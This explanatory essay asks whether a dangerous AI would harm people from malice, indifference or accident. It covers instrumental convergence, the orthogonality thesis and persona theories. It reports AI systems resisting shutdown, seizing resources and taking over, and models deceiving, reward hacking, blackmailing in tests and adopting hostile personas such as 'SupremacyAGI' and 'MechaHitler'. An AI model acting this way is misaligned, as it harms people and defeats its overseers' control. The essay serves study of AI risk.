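# Would dangerous AI be malicious? Hatred, indifference, accident and collateral harm

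## What would count as malice, accident or collateral harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, operate computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and many researchers think more advanced systems could do serious harm. The worst case they discuss is a takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world and humans cannot reverse it. People who share this worry picture the harm very differently. Some imagine a machine that hates people, some imagine one that is indifferent to them, and some imagine something closer to an industrial accident.

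People disagree about both what the AI would want and how far the harm would spread beyond whatever it was aiming at. Answering one question leaves the other open. In 1990, a man set fire to a social club in the Bronx after an argument with his former girlfriend, who worked there, and killed 87 people. In 1974, an arsonist set fire to a bowling alley in Port Chester, New York, to cover up a minor burglary, and killed 24 people in the nightclub next door. The two men had different motives, but both killed a crowd of strangers. Hatred as strong as that of the man in the Bronx can also do much narrower harm, as when a poisoner kills only one person.

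### Five relations to a harm

An agent, human or artificial, can want a harm as an end, use it as a means, foresee and accept it, risk it recklessly, or fail to foresee it. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for US states' criminal laws, makes similar distinctions with four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

| What the agent does | Example | Level of fault in the Code |
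|---|---|---|
| Wants the harm as an end | An arsonist burns a house because he wants the family inside to suffer | Purpose |
| Uses the harm as a means | An arsonist kills a watchman so that nobody can identify him | Purpose |
| Foresees and accepts the harm | An owner burns his garage for the insurance, knowing that the neighbour's car beside it will burn too | Knowledge |
| Risks the harm recklessly | The owner knows that the fire may well reach the neighbour's house, and lights it anyway | Recklessness |
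| Does not foresee the harm | The fire kills a man asleep in the garage, and the owner never thought that anyone might be there | Negligence if he should have been aware of the risk, otherwise none |

Under the Code, a person acts purposely when the result is his "conscious object", and knowingly when he is aware that the result is practically certain. He acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. He acts negligently when he should be aware of such a risk but is not.

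The match is weakest at the top of the table, where purpose covers both ends and means. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was a step in his plan. Older statutes used words such as "maliciously", but the Code's drafters urged legislatures to drop them because, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, they have no fixed meaning. Courts can often ignore the distinction between ends and means, but anyone trying to predict an AI system needs it. An agent that harms people as a means will stop when it finds an easier way to reach its goal, while an agent that wants the harm itself will continue.

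Malice should be defined narrowly, as wanting harm to others for its own sake. Misanthropy is malice or contempt directed at humans as a group. Instrumental harm is harm that an agent does on purpose because it helps achieve another goal, and it need not involve ill will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of surgeons who amputate a limb to save a life and regret the disability they cause.

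Indifference means giving no weight to a harm either way. Suppose that an agent ranks outcomes by G + wH, where G measures how far it reaches its goal, H measures the harm to others, and w is the weight it gives to that harm. If w is positive, the agent is malicious and will sacrifice some of its goal to see people hurt. If w is zero, it is indifferent and will sacrifice nothing either to cause harm or to prevent it. If w is negative, it will give up some of its goal to spare people. An indifferent agent still does instrumental harm whenever harm raises G, and so does a caring one if the gain is large enough. We can therefore learn little about w from a single harmful act, and much more from whether the agent chooses a less harmful option when doing so would lower G slightly.

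### Telling the relations apart from outside

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for intention that does not require knowing the agent's thoughts. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car with it. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were guaranteed to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

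The same test also applies to instrumental goals. A robot whose task is to fetch coffee may resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. If it were certain to stay on regardless, it wouldn't need to resist, so the resistance was intentional. Like the Code, the test doesn't distinguish ends from means, but a further step does, which is to give the robot its coffee and see whether it still resists. If coffee was its only goal, it has no reason left to resist.

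Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use an example from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not kill him intentionally. An AI system with hostile aims could likewise do its worst damage by mistake.

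None of this requires feelings, because saying that an AI "wants" something describes what its behaviour is organised around. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, likewise define intentionality as a profile of behaviour and make no claim about consciousness. They propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features (purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence over time and coherence between steps) and averaging the scores, though they have not yet validated the scale. The paper's more useful idea is that the score depends on design, so the same model should look more intentional once developers give it a lasting memory, deeper planning and freer use of tools.

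The test with Bob's garage gives the right answer from behaviour alone only if the agent is "robustly optimal", which roughly means that it adjusts to every such change in the way that serves it best. No existing language model is that consistent. Ashton points out that some game-playing programs reach superhuman skill without explicitly predicting the result of any action, so it is unclear what they could be said to foresee. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, so a shocking AI incident will tend to look more deliberate than the same behaviour with a harmless result.

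### How far the harm spreads

Collateral harm is harm to people or things that the agent was not targeting and whose harm served none of its purposes. Philosophers often illustrate the second condition with two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's will, and the other bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. The two raids may kill the same number of people, but only the second raid's civilian deaths are collateral, because the first pilot's plan depends on killing civilians.

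A person can have different attitudes toward different victims of the same act. LawShelf's *Model Penal Code’s Mens Rea*, a lesson on the mental element of crime, describes a woman who puts a bomb on a plane to kill her former husband and his new wife. She feels bad about the other 98 passengers but goes ahead. She kills the couple purposely and the 98 knowingly. Her malice is directed at only two of the hundred people she kills, and asking whether "the attack" was malicious would miss that difference.

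| | Precise | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | A poisoner kills one chosen victim | An arsonist burns a crowded building to hurt one person in it |
| **Not malicious** | Plotters take power in a bloodless coup | A chemical plant explodes and kills its neighbours |

An agent can be precise and still do great harm. If it aims to kill everyone and succeeds, it is perfectly precise, and none of the deaths are collateral. The bloodless coup counts as precise because the plotters wanted power, took it, and did little else, but the loss of political freedom may still be very grave. Clumsiness also doesn't excuse a motive, since an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.

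Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose an AI system pumps the air out of a control room to stop the operators from typing. Its plan only requires them to be inactive, yet few people would call their deaths a mere side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution.

### How developers make a language model

Most of the evidence on AI motives comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each model is a neural network, made up of many simple, connected processing units. Developers train the network rather than writing its behaviour line by line. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes an error. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of training.

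The first stage of training, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network receives the beginning of a text, such as a novel, a news article, a program or an argument on a web forum, and learns to predict what comes next. Good prediction requires more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. It learns to do this for a great many real and fictional characters, including murderers, tyrants and homicidal robots. A persona is a character that a model can adopt, with its typical motives and manner.

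A pretrained model makes a poor assistant. When given the question "What's the capital of France?", it may continue with the capitals of Germany and Italy. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that this is because lists of such questions are common on the internet. So developers train the model further, first on examples of good conversations and then with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. For an early assistant in 2022, OpenAI paid 40 contractors to rank alternative answers and trained the model towards the ones they preferred. After such training, the model plays the character of a helpful assistant nearly all the time, but it can sometimes be easily pushed out of that character. In February 2024, users found that a prompt addressing Microsoft's Copilot as "SupremacyAGI" could get it to demand obedience and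 threaten people with torture. Microsoft patched the fault within days.

A later kind of reinforcement learning uses tasks whose results a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The score depends on whether the answer passes the check, rather than on whether a person likes it. This has made models much better at hard problems, but it also allows reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

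The same training teaches models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer or act. Researchers read these texts for signs of motive, although a model's written reasons may not match the process that produced its behaviour. Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a command line, and letting it work towards a goal over many steps. With the right access, an agent can delete a company's database, while a chatbot can only describe how to do it.

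### Why people dispute the word "accident"

By 2019, people commonly divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both words direct attention to the last step before the harm. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers were trying to impress a new chief executive and feared that jerky stops would make the car look worse than its competitors. The last step before the harm was the software's failure to act in time, but that failure resulted from a risk the engineers had taken under commercial pressure.

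Some harms would fit neither "malice" nor "accident". In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines a businessman, Bob, who buys an AI system that makes his company thrive, even though he suspects that such systems will control everything in a few hundred years, much as companies buy petrol vehicles. When the machines do take control, Bob has knowingly chosen that outcome, the machines have pursued values that nobody meant to give them, and legislators have inadvertently allowed it.

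In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Krueger (2023) objected to both terms. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) Krueger expected people who should know better to deploy AI recklessly, and thought that "accident" excuses them by making an obvious danger sound unforeseeable. Krueger also objected to "misuse" because it suggests a villain who sets out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do.

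Many of the replies disputed what the word "accident" implies. John Wentworth associated industrial accidents with painfully obvious risks that nobody had mitigated. Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes added that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, the partial meltdown of an American nuclear reactor, assigned plenty of blame. On the other side, Olivier Coutu noted that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it sounds like an excuse, and Rob Bensinger complained that it sounds minor.

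Byrnes also defended the distinction between wanted and unwanted outcomes. If an AI kills everyone, it matters whether the people who switched it on wanted that, and newcomers tend to assume that they must have. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident. Both points are sound, and they are compatible because Krueger was drawing a different distinction, between foreseeable and unforeseeable outcomes.

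A bigger difficulty for the question of malice is that "accident" in this debate describes what the humans intended or knew, and leaves out what the AI did. If an AI killed people out of hatred, against the wishes of everyone who built it, the killings would be an accident in Byrnes's sense. Bengio and colleagues likewise list loss of control over AI under "malfunctions", alongside fabricated facts and faulty code. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, classifies harms partly by what the AI knew. The paper uses "misalignment" for cases where the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and "mistake" for cases where the AI does not know, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without realising that the line needs maintenance. Its "knowingly" is broader than the Code's knowledge, because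 it includes a bias that training has made instinctive. But these labels do at least describe the AI, and a full description of an incident has to describe each party separately, saying for example that the engineers were reckless and that the software did not foresee the harm.

### Four expectations

People who expect indifference think that an AI would harm humans as a means to some goal, or as a side effect of pursuing it, because human welfare was not part of that goal. Others fear that a model could settle into one of the hostile personas in its training text and pursue harm for its own sake. Those who expect accidents think that AI failures will resemble an explosion at a chemical plant, with errors that vary from one attempt to the next and serve no consistent goal. A fourth group expects a more capable AI to achieve its aims with less needless collateral damage, whatever its motive.

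## The view that AI would harm people out of indifference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years, wrote the best-known statement of this view. He said that the AI neither hates people nor loves them, but that they are made of atoms it "can use for something else". The sentence comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter drafted for a book on global catastrophes published in 2008. It describes an AI that can build machines atom by atom and could therefore rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Such an AI's projects would kill everyone, without any need for robot armies or blackmail, unless it considered their effects on living things when choosing them.

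The argument behind the sentence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence can serve almost any goal.
2. Most goals give human welfare no weight.
3. Resources and freedom from interference help with most goals.
4. So a powerful AI would harm people without hating them, because they are in its way or because it can use what they are made of.

This view rules out malice because it holds that most goals give human welfare no weight. To hate people, an AI would need a goal that refers to them, and such a goal is as rare and specific among all possible goals as a goal of caring for them. The same claim implies that the harm would be widespread, because an AI would have no reason to spare anything its goal ignores, including cities if it needed land and energy.

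In 2016 Yudkowsky restated the point in economic terms for the sceptical economist Bryan Caplan. As Caplan (2016) quotes him, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips does not hate you, but leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, which is the paperclips it could have made from you.

### Intelligence can serve almost any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named this claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent AI could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi.

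*Orthogonality*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the common feeling that a really intelligent machine would notice its goal was pointless and do something better. It describes a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person would work out how to make cubes efficiently, and wouldn't give up because cubes are boring. If the mental machinery that does this planning were connected directly to a machine's actions, the machine would plan in the same way but make cubes for no further reason.

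The thesis can hold even if some things are objectively right. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly, and so could a machine that lacks whatever faculty responds to moral facts.

All this supports a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that it is easy to give an AI any particular goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that any training method will instil some preferences more easily than others. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* adds that the space of possible designs includes nice AIs too. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that advocates argue that an unfriendly AI is possible and then proceed as if they had shown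 it to be likely. The complaint is fair wherever someone does this, but the possibility still matters because it means we cannot rely on intelligence alone to make a machine kind. Caplan, who disputes much of Yudkowsky's case, agreed that AIs are not automatically nice.

### Most goals give people no weight

Yudkowsky supports this premise mainly with an imaginary map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny circle on it, all other living things occupy a slightly larger one, and AI designs could lie anywhere in the remaining space. He wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Bostrom adds that it would be easier to give an AI a goal such as counting sand than human-like values, which nobody knows how to write down.

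In the formula G + wH, where w is the weight that an agent gives to harm to others, the premise is that w is zero. This makes sense only as a claim about causes, namely that a goal contains no term for people unless something in the AI's making put one there. If w were a random number, it would almost never be exactly zero, and half of all AIs would be at least slightly malicious. The premise is a reasonable default for a paperclip machine, but it is less obviously right for an AI trained on human writing.

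Bostrom allowed that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, although the copying could corrupt them. A language model falls somewhere between that copied brain and his sand-counting AI, because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing but is not a copy of anyone's brain.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training neural networks tends to produce strange, complicated preferences that nobody intended, and that these will diverge from human welfare once the AI has the power to act on them. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument by someone who agrees with about half of their book, lists among the book's premises that a superintelligent AI will almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect. This is a much stronger claim than saying such an AI is possible. Defending it also requires ruling out AIs that care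 about people a little or find them useful. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's companion site, answers that an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly, and that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Whether even slight concern would make an AI spare people is a separate dispute.

### Resources and freedom help with most goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this premise well known in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

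Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, told a conference audience that a sufficiently capable robot that only plays chess would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, for the same reason as the robot that fetches coffee. It would also copy itself to other machines and steal resources, because more computing power means better chess. It would bear its victims no ill will, but it would have no particular concern about whom it hurt. Omohundro compared it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

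Bostrom generalised the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named five: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns without feeling any urge to, because doing so averts trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

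Even an AI with a small goal can have reason to acquire a lot of resources. Suppose an AI wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it could keep using more resources to check. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI has no reason to stop as long as checking doesn't require giving up anything it values. Similarly, an AI that cared only about its home planet could still want the rest of the galaxy's matter to build defences for the planet and computers to plan how to use the planet.

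Bostrom observes in a footnote that humans might be threats to the AI and are certainly physical resources. An AI that killed its operators to stop them from switching it off would be doing instrumental harm. One that covered the world's farmland with solar panels and let people starve would be doing collateral harm. In both cases, the harm is widespread because the AI's project is vast, and even a competent AI could cause it.

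The premise has exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that many humans turn down high-powered careers and don't want to improve themselves in Omohundro's sense. For the drives to be universal, either AIs must differ from these people, or these people would have to acquire the drives on becoming superintelligent. Omohundro gives no real evidence for either possibility.

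An indifferent AI's power also affects whether it would harm people. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AIs that are indifferent to humans and might win a conflict with them but cannot be sure of it. A lower chance of winning weakens the AI's motive to fight, so its choice depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperating instead. Bostrom likewise accepts that an AI with poor technology, or with rivals as strong as itself, may not find it worthwhile to seize more resources. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that nobody can resist, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind when he wrote about atoms.

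### The charge of anthropomorphism

Holders of this view think that people who talk of evil machines are projecting human psychology onto things that do not have it. Yudkowsky's favourite example is the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. An insect from another planet would have no reason to find her attractive, but the artist did, and he mistook his own reaction for a property of the woman.

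Yudkowsky argues that people make this mistake because every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human. The quickest way to predict another human is to imagine being in their place, and we also do this when it doesn't work. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, who told people stories about Uncomp, a computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. When answering questions about them, people tended to treat Uncomp as if it were in one place and did one thing at a time. They did the same with God, even though they said they believed God has no such limits.

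The closest example to misanthropy comes from the film *The Matrix*. Agent Smith, a program, seems calm until he interrogates a prisoner, when he confesses his disgust with humanity and his face shows it as a human face would. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the similar idea that AIs will take revenge on us for making them work without pay, even though it would support their conclusion. Human vengefulness depends on particular neural circuitry with its own evolutionary history, and a machine can be highly intelligent without any equivalent.

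They also reject what they call mechanomorphism, the opposite mistake of assuming that a machine will follow its instructions blindly, like a runaway lawnmower, and never realise that people wanted something else. They think an AI that predicts the world well enough to be dangerous will also know exactly what its operators meant, but they fear it will not care. In legal terms, this AI acts knowingly, so their view differs from the expectation that AI disasters will be accidents.

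The charge works well against anyone whose only reason for expecting hatred is that a mistreated human would feel it, but it does not show that AIs will be indifferent. Yudkowsky himself warned against inferring what an AI will do from what it could do. He parodied the inference by predicting that superintelligent machines will fill the future with city-sized cheesecakes because they will be able to bake them. LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* applies the warning to the argument that an AI would wipe out humanity because it could. Someone who predicts indifference has to explain where the AI's motives come from, just like someone who predicts malice.

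### From "misaligned" to "catastrophic"

A paper of June 2026 examines how much of the conclusion really follows from instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims inside Bostrom's thesis and argues that a catastrophe requires a third:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
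- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals. But he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent has many goals at once, so the fact that power serves one of them does not show that the agent would sacrifice the others to get it.

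A common reply is that AIs will be misaligned, that is, have goals their makers would not want. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would not endanger anyone. Catastrophe would require one of two much larger errors. The AI might count the disempowerment of humanity as far less bad than it should, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value some other goal so highly that the amount it could realistically achieve would outweigh even a proper concern for people, which he calls rapid swamping. In the formula, w is too close to zero in the first case, and G grows too large in the second.

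The usual evidence for misalignment comes from small systems. Researchers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad grants that such errors will continue and that some will escape notice, but says that none is nearly large enough to cause a catastrophe. He also doubts that they carry over to language models, which understand instructions far better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined an AI that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives tumours to every living person to test drugs on them. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this. It said that it would not, and that its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

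This is weak evidence because it comes from a couple of chats and shows only that the model can state the right objection, which Yudkowsky and Soares never doubted. They expect a superintelligent cube-maker to pass any written exam in ethics. An indifferent AI and a caring one could give the same answer in a chat, and would act differently only when sparing people conflicted with one of their goals.

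Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical case is stronger. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems about an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. A state has high power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

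Suppose an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room contains several states it can move between, while shutdown is a single permanent state. If the agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut down. But if we swap the 3 with the value of a state in the right-hand room, it will go right instead. Turner and colleagues proved that, across all such reshufflings, keeping more options open is optimal at least as often as keeping fewer. In this sense, avoiding shutdown is optimal for "most" goals. They conjectured that agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

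Thorstad objects that the theorem concerns shutdown, while the argument depends mainly on the conjecture about resources. He also challenges the use of state counts to predict behaviour. His example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland offers more states than either room, so by the same theorem most goals favour going there. If real agents would go there, engineers have an easy way to make a dangerous AI harmless. If they would not, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

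Thorstad's last objection is that reshuffling values reveals little about an agent whose values came from training. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. One can describe a version of him with these preferences reversed, and many more versions that would blackmail or murder her, but it does not follow that he is lucky to have turned out the way he did.

These objections defeat the attempt to get a probability by counting goals. They weaken Omohundro's chess robot argument much less, because the robot resists being unplugged because its goal is to play chess, regardless of how many states there are. The remaining question is whether training gives an AI other concerns strong enough to hold it back, and on this Thorstad assumes nearly as much as his opponents do. He reasons that a superintelligent agent would need only an imperfect capacity for moral learning to conclude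 that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. But according to the orthogonality thesis, an agent could reach that conclusion without being motivated to act on it.

### Models that learn from human text

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote before large language models existed, and their examples are machines with a single simple goal. A language model starts out by learning to predict human writing, so its goals are not a random sample from all possible minds. Thorstad thinks that the breadth of this training makes crude errors like the key collector's unlikely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has criticised the older argument for leaving out the human-like motives that models may pick up from text.

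Yudkowsky and Soares reply on the companion site, in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, with the example of an actress who studies all the drunks in a particular bar until she can predict what each will say. She does not become drunk in the process. If she did, she would confuse one drunk with another and predict them less well, so training that rewarded good predictions would push her away from drunkenness. Humans often predict anger by feeling a little of it, but this works because all human brains are built alike, and a language model is not built like them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a model's human manner is a mask over something that is not very human.

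The argument applies to kind characters as well as cruel ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if developers trained a model only on humanity's kindest writing, the character it played might move them to tears but would not be real. By the same reasoning, the threats that users drew out of Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 were a performance, not evidence of hatred.

The actress example is persuasive for a system that only predicts, since such a system must keep many characters apart. But developers then train the model to act as one character nearly all the time. An actress who played the same part every day for years, while someone adjusted her brain to improve the performance, would have less need to keep a separate self behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that expecting the performer to come to resemble the part requires further argument, but so does expecting it to have alien goals of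 its own and to act on them.

A model may harm people just by playing a malicious character. If it plays a vengeful employee and deletes a company's records, the records are gone whether or not it had any real desire for revenge.

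## The view that AI could take on malice from human writing

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes Claude, argues that language models inherit a wide range of human-like motives, as well as a human manner, from the text used in pretraining. He thinks later training mostly selects and refines these motives rather than giving the model a new goal. Some of the motives in human writing are destructive, so a model could end up with one of them.

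Amodei rejects the idea that training a model to obey is enough to make it safe, because models have already deceived people, cheated on tasks and blackmailed fictional employees in tests. He also rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seize control. That claim rests on a version of instrumental convergence in which power helps with nearly all of a model's training tasks, so the model learns a general habit of seeking it. Amodei objects that this argument assumes a model has a "single, coherent, narrow goal" and treats everything else as a means to it. Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more complicated than that, and training can teach a model how to do a task as well as what to achieve.

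The charge applies more to Omohundro's chess robot than to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect an AI to have many strange preferences. An AI with a hundred odd goals could still want money and computers to pursue all of them. The point about methods is harder to answer, because a model that learned to run a business from the writing of honest managers may have picked up their scruples along with their skills. It might then never consider some of the routes to power that the argument relies on.

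Amodei gives four examples of what could go wrong instead:

- A model that has read many stories about AI rebellions might come to expect rebellion of itself, and rebel.
- A model might take moral ideas to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves extermination because people eat animals and have driven species extinct.
- A model might conclude that it is in a video game, which it wins by defeating all the other players.
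- A model might develop a personality that we would call psychotic, paranoid or violent in a person.

He adds that even the pursuit of power could come from personality, since some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve.

Only some of these examples involve malice in the narrow sense. An AI with a violent personality may want people to suffer, and one that wants to avenge animals may despise humanity. An AI that thinks it is in a video game is mistaken about its situation. An AI that rebels because it learned to from fiction is following a plot in which some machines rebel out of hatred and others to survive. But in each example the AI's reasons concern people. Such goals may be as rare among all possible goals as Yudkowsky thinks, but they are common in human writing, which is mostly about people.

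Amodei does not think any of this is probable from first principles. He expects models to develop many strange behaviours, some of them persistent, and some of the persistent ones destructive. He compares this to the small share of people who grow up with decent values and still do terrible things because of psychopathy, mistreatment or a grievance. But people vary widely, while AI companies use similar training methods and may build on a few underlying models, so the same fault could appear in many systems at once.

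### From predicting text to playing a character

The theory behind this argument comes from *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, writers on AI safety in the 2010s had debated three designs: agents, which pursue a goal unaided; genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next; and oracles, which only answer questions. *Simulators* argued that language models such as GPT are none of these. On this view, a language model is more like the laws of physics, which govern a hunting wolf but do not share its goal of eating. The model can likewise produce a character with goals without having those goals itself.

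Marks and colleagues set out the current version of this theory in their paper on the persona selection model. It begins with text prediction, which requires a model to infer what kind of person wrote a text and what the people in it want. Understanding AI tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained as an assistant. Given 143 words of an article published after the model's release, it identified the author, the journalist Timothy B. Lee.

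Developers can turn such a predictor into a crude assistant by formatting the text as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", because a helpful answer is then a likely next line. One early version put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. At this point the model has very little information about the Assistant character, and later training supplies the rest.

On this theory, each training example is evidence about the character, because it raises the question of what sort of character would answer in this way. In its simplest form, the model updates by Bayes' rule:

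P(character | example) ∝ P(example | character) × P(character)

The last term is how plausible the character was beforehand, given the pretraining text. Suppose developers want to keep a model's instructions secret, so they train it to tell users that it doesn't know its instructions. With invented numbers, say the Assistant starts with a 90% chance of being honest and a 10% chance of being dishonest, and an honest character would tell this lie 1% of the time and a dishonest one 50%. After one training example, the probability that the Assistant is dishonest rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%. Training the model to say that it can't reveal its instructions would avoid this.

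Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian version is somewhat too strong. But the general idea explains why training a model on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many other ways. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

The model also learns, soon after its later training begins, that the Assistant is an AI, so it draws on what people have written about AIs, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator. In one test, researchers wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4 about not revealing its secret goal, and the model finished the sentence by giving its goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this. The likely source is writing about paperclip-making machines, so a thought experiment meant to show the danger of an indifferent AI has also become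 a role for models to imitate.

The theory also allows for revenge, which Yudkowsky and Soares thought would require particular neural circuitry. Most human characters would resent having to work without pay or consent. If a model represents the Assistant as a character in that position, it may make the Assistant resentful too, and a resentful Assistant with access to tools could sabotage its developer.

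Marks and colleagues cite evidence from inside the models. Christina Lu and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how closely a model's current character resembles the Assistant, which lies at one extreme, near helpful human professionals. The same pattern exists before any assistant training, so developers seem to be selecting from a range of characters that pretraining created. Emotional conversations can push a model away from the Assistant end of that range.

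### Three hostile chatbots

Chatbots have adopted hostile characters in public several times. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, talked for two hours with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. It told him it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife. A year later Copilot, using the name "SupremacyAGI", called itself the user's "superior" and "master" in replies that Understanding AI quotes. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a villain in a 1992 video game. xAI had recently instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

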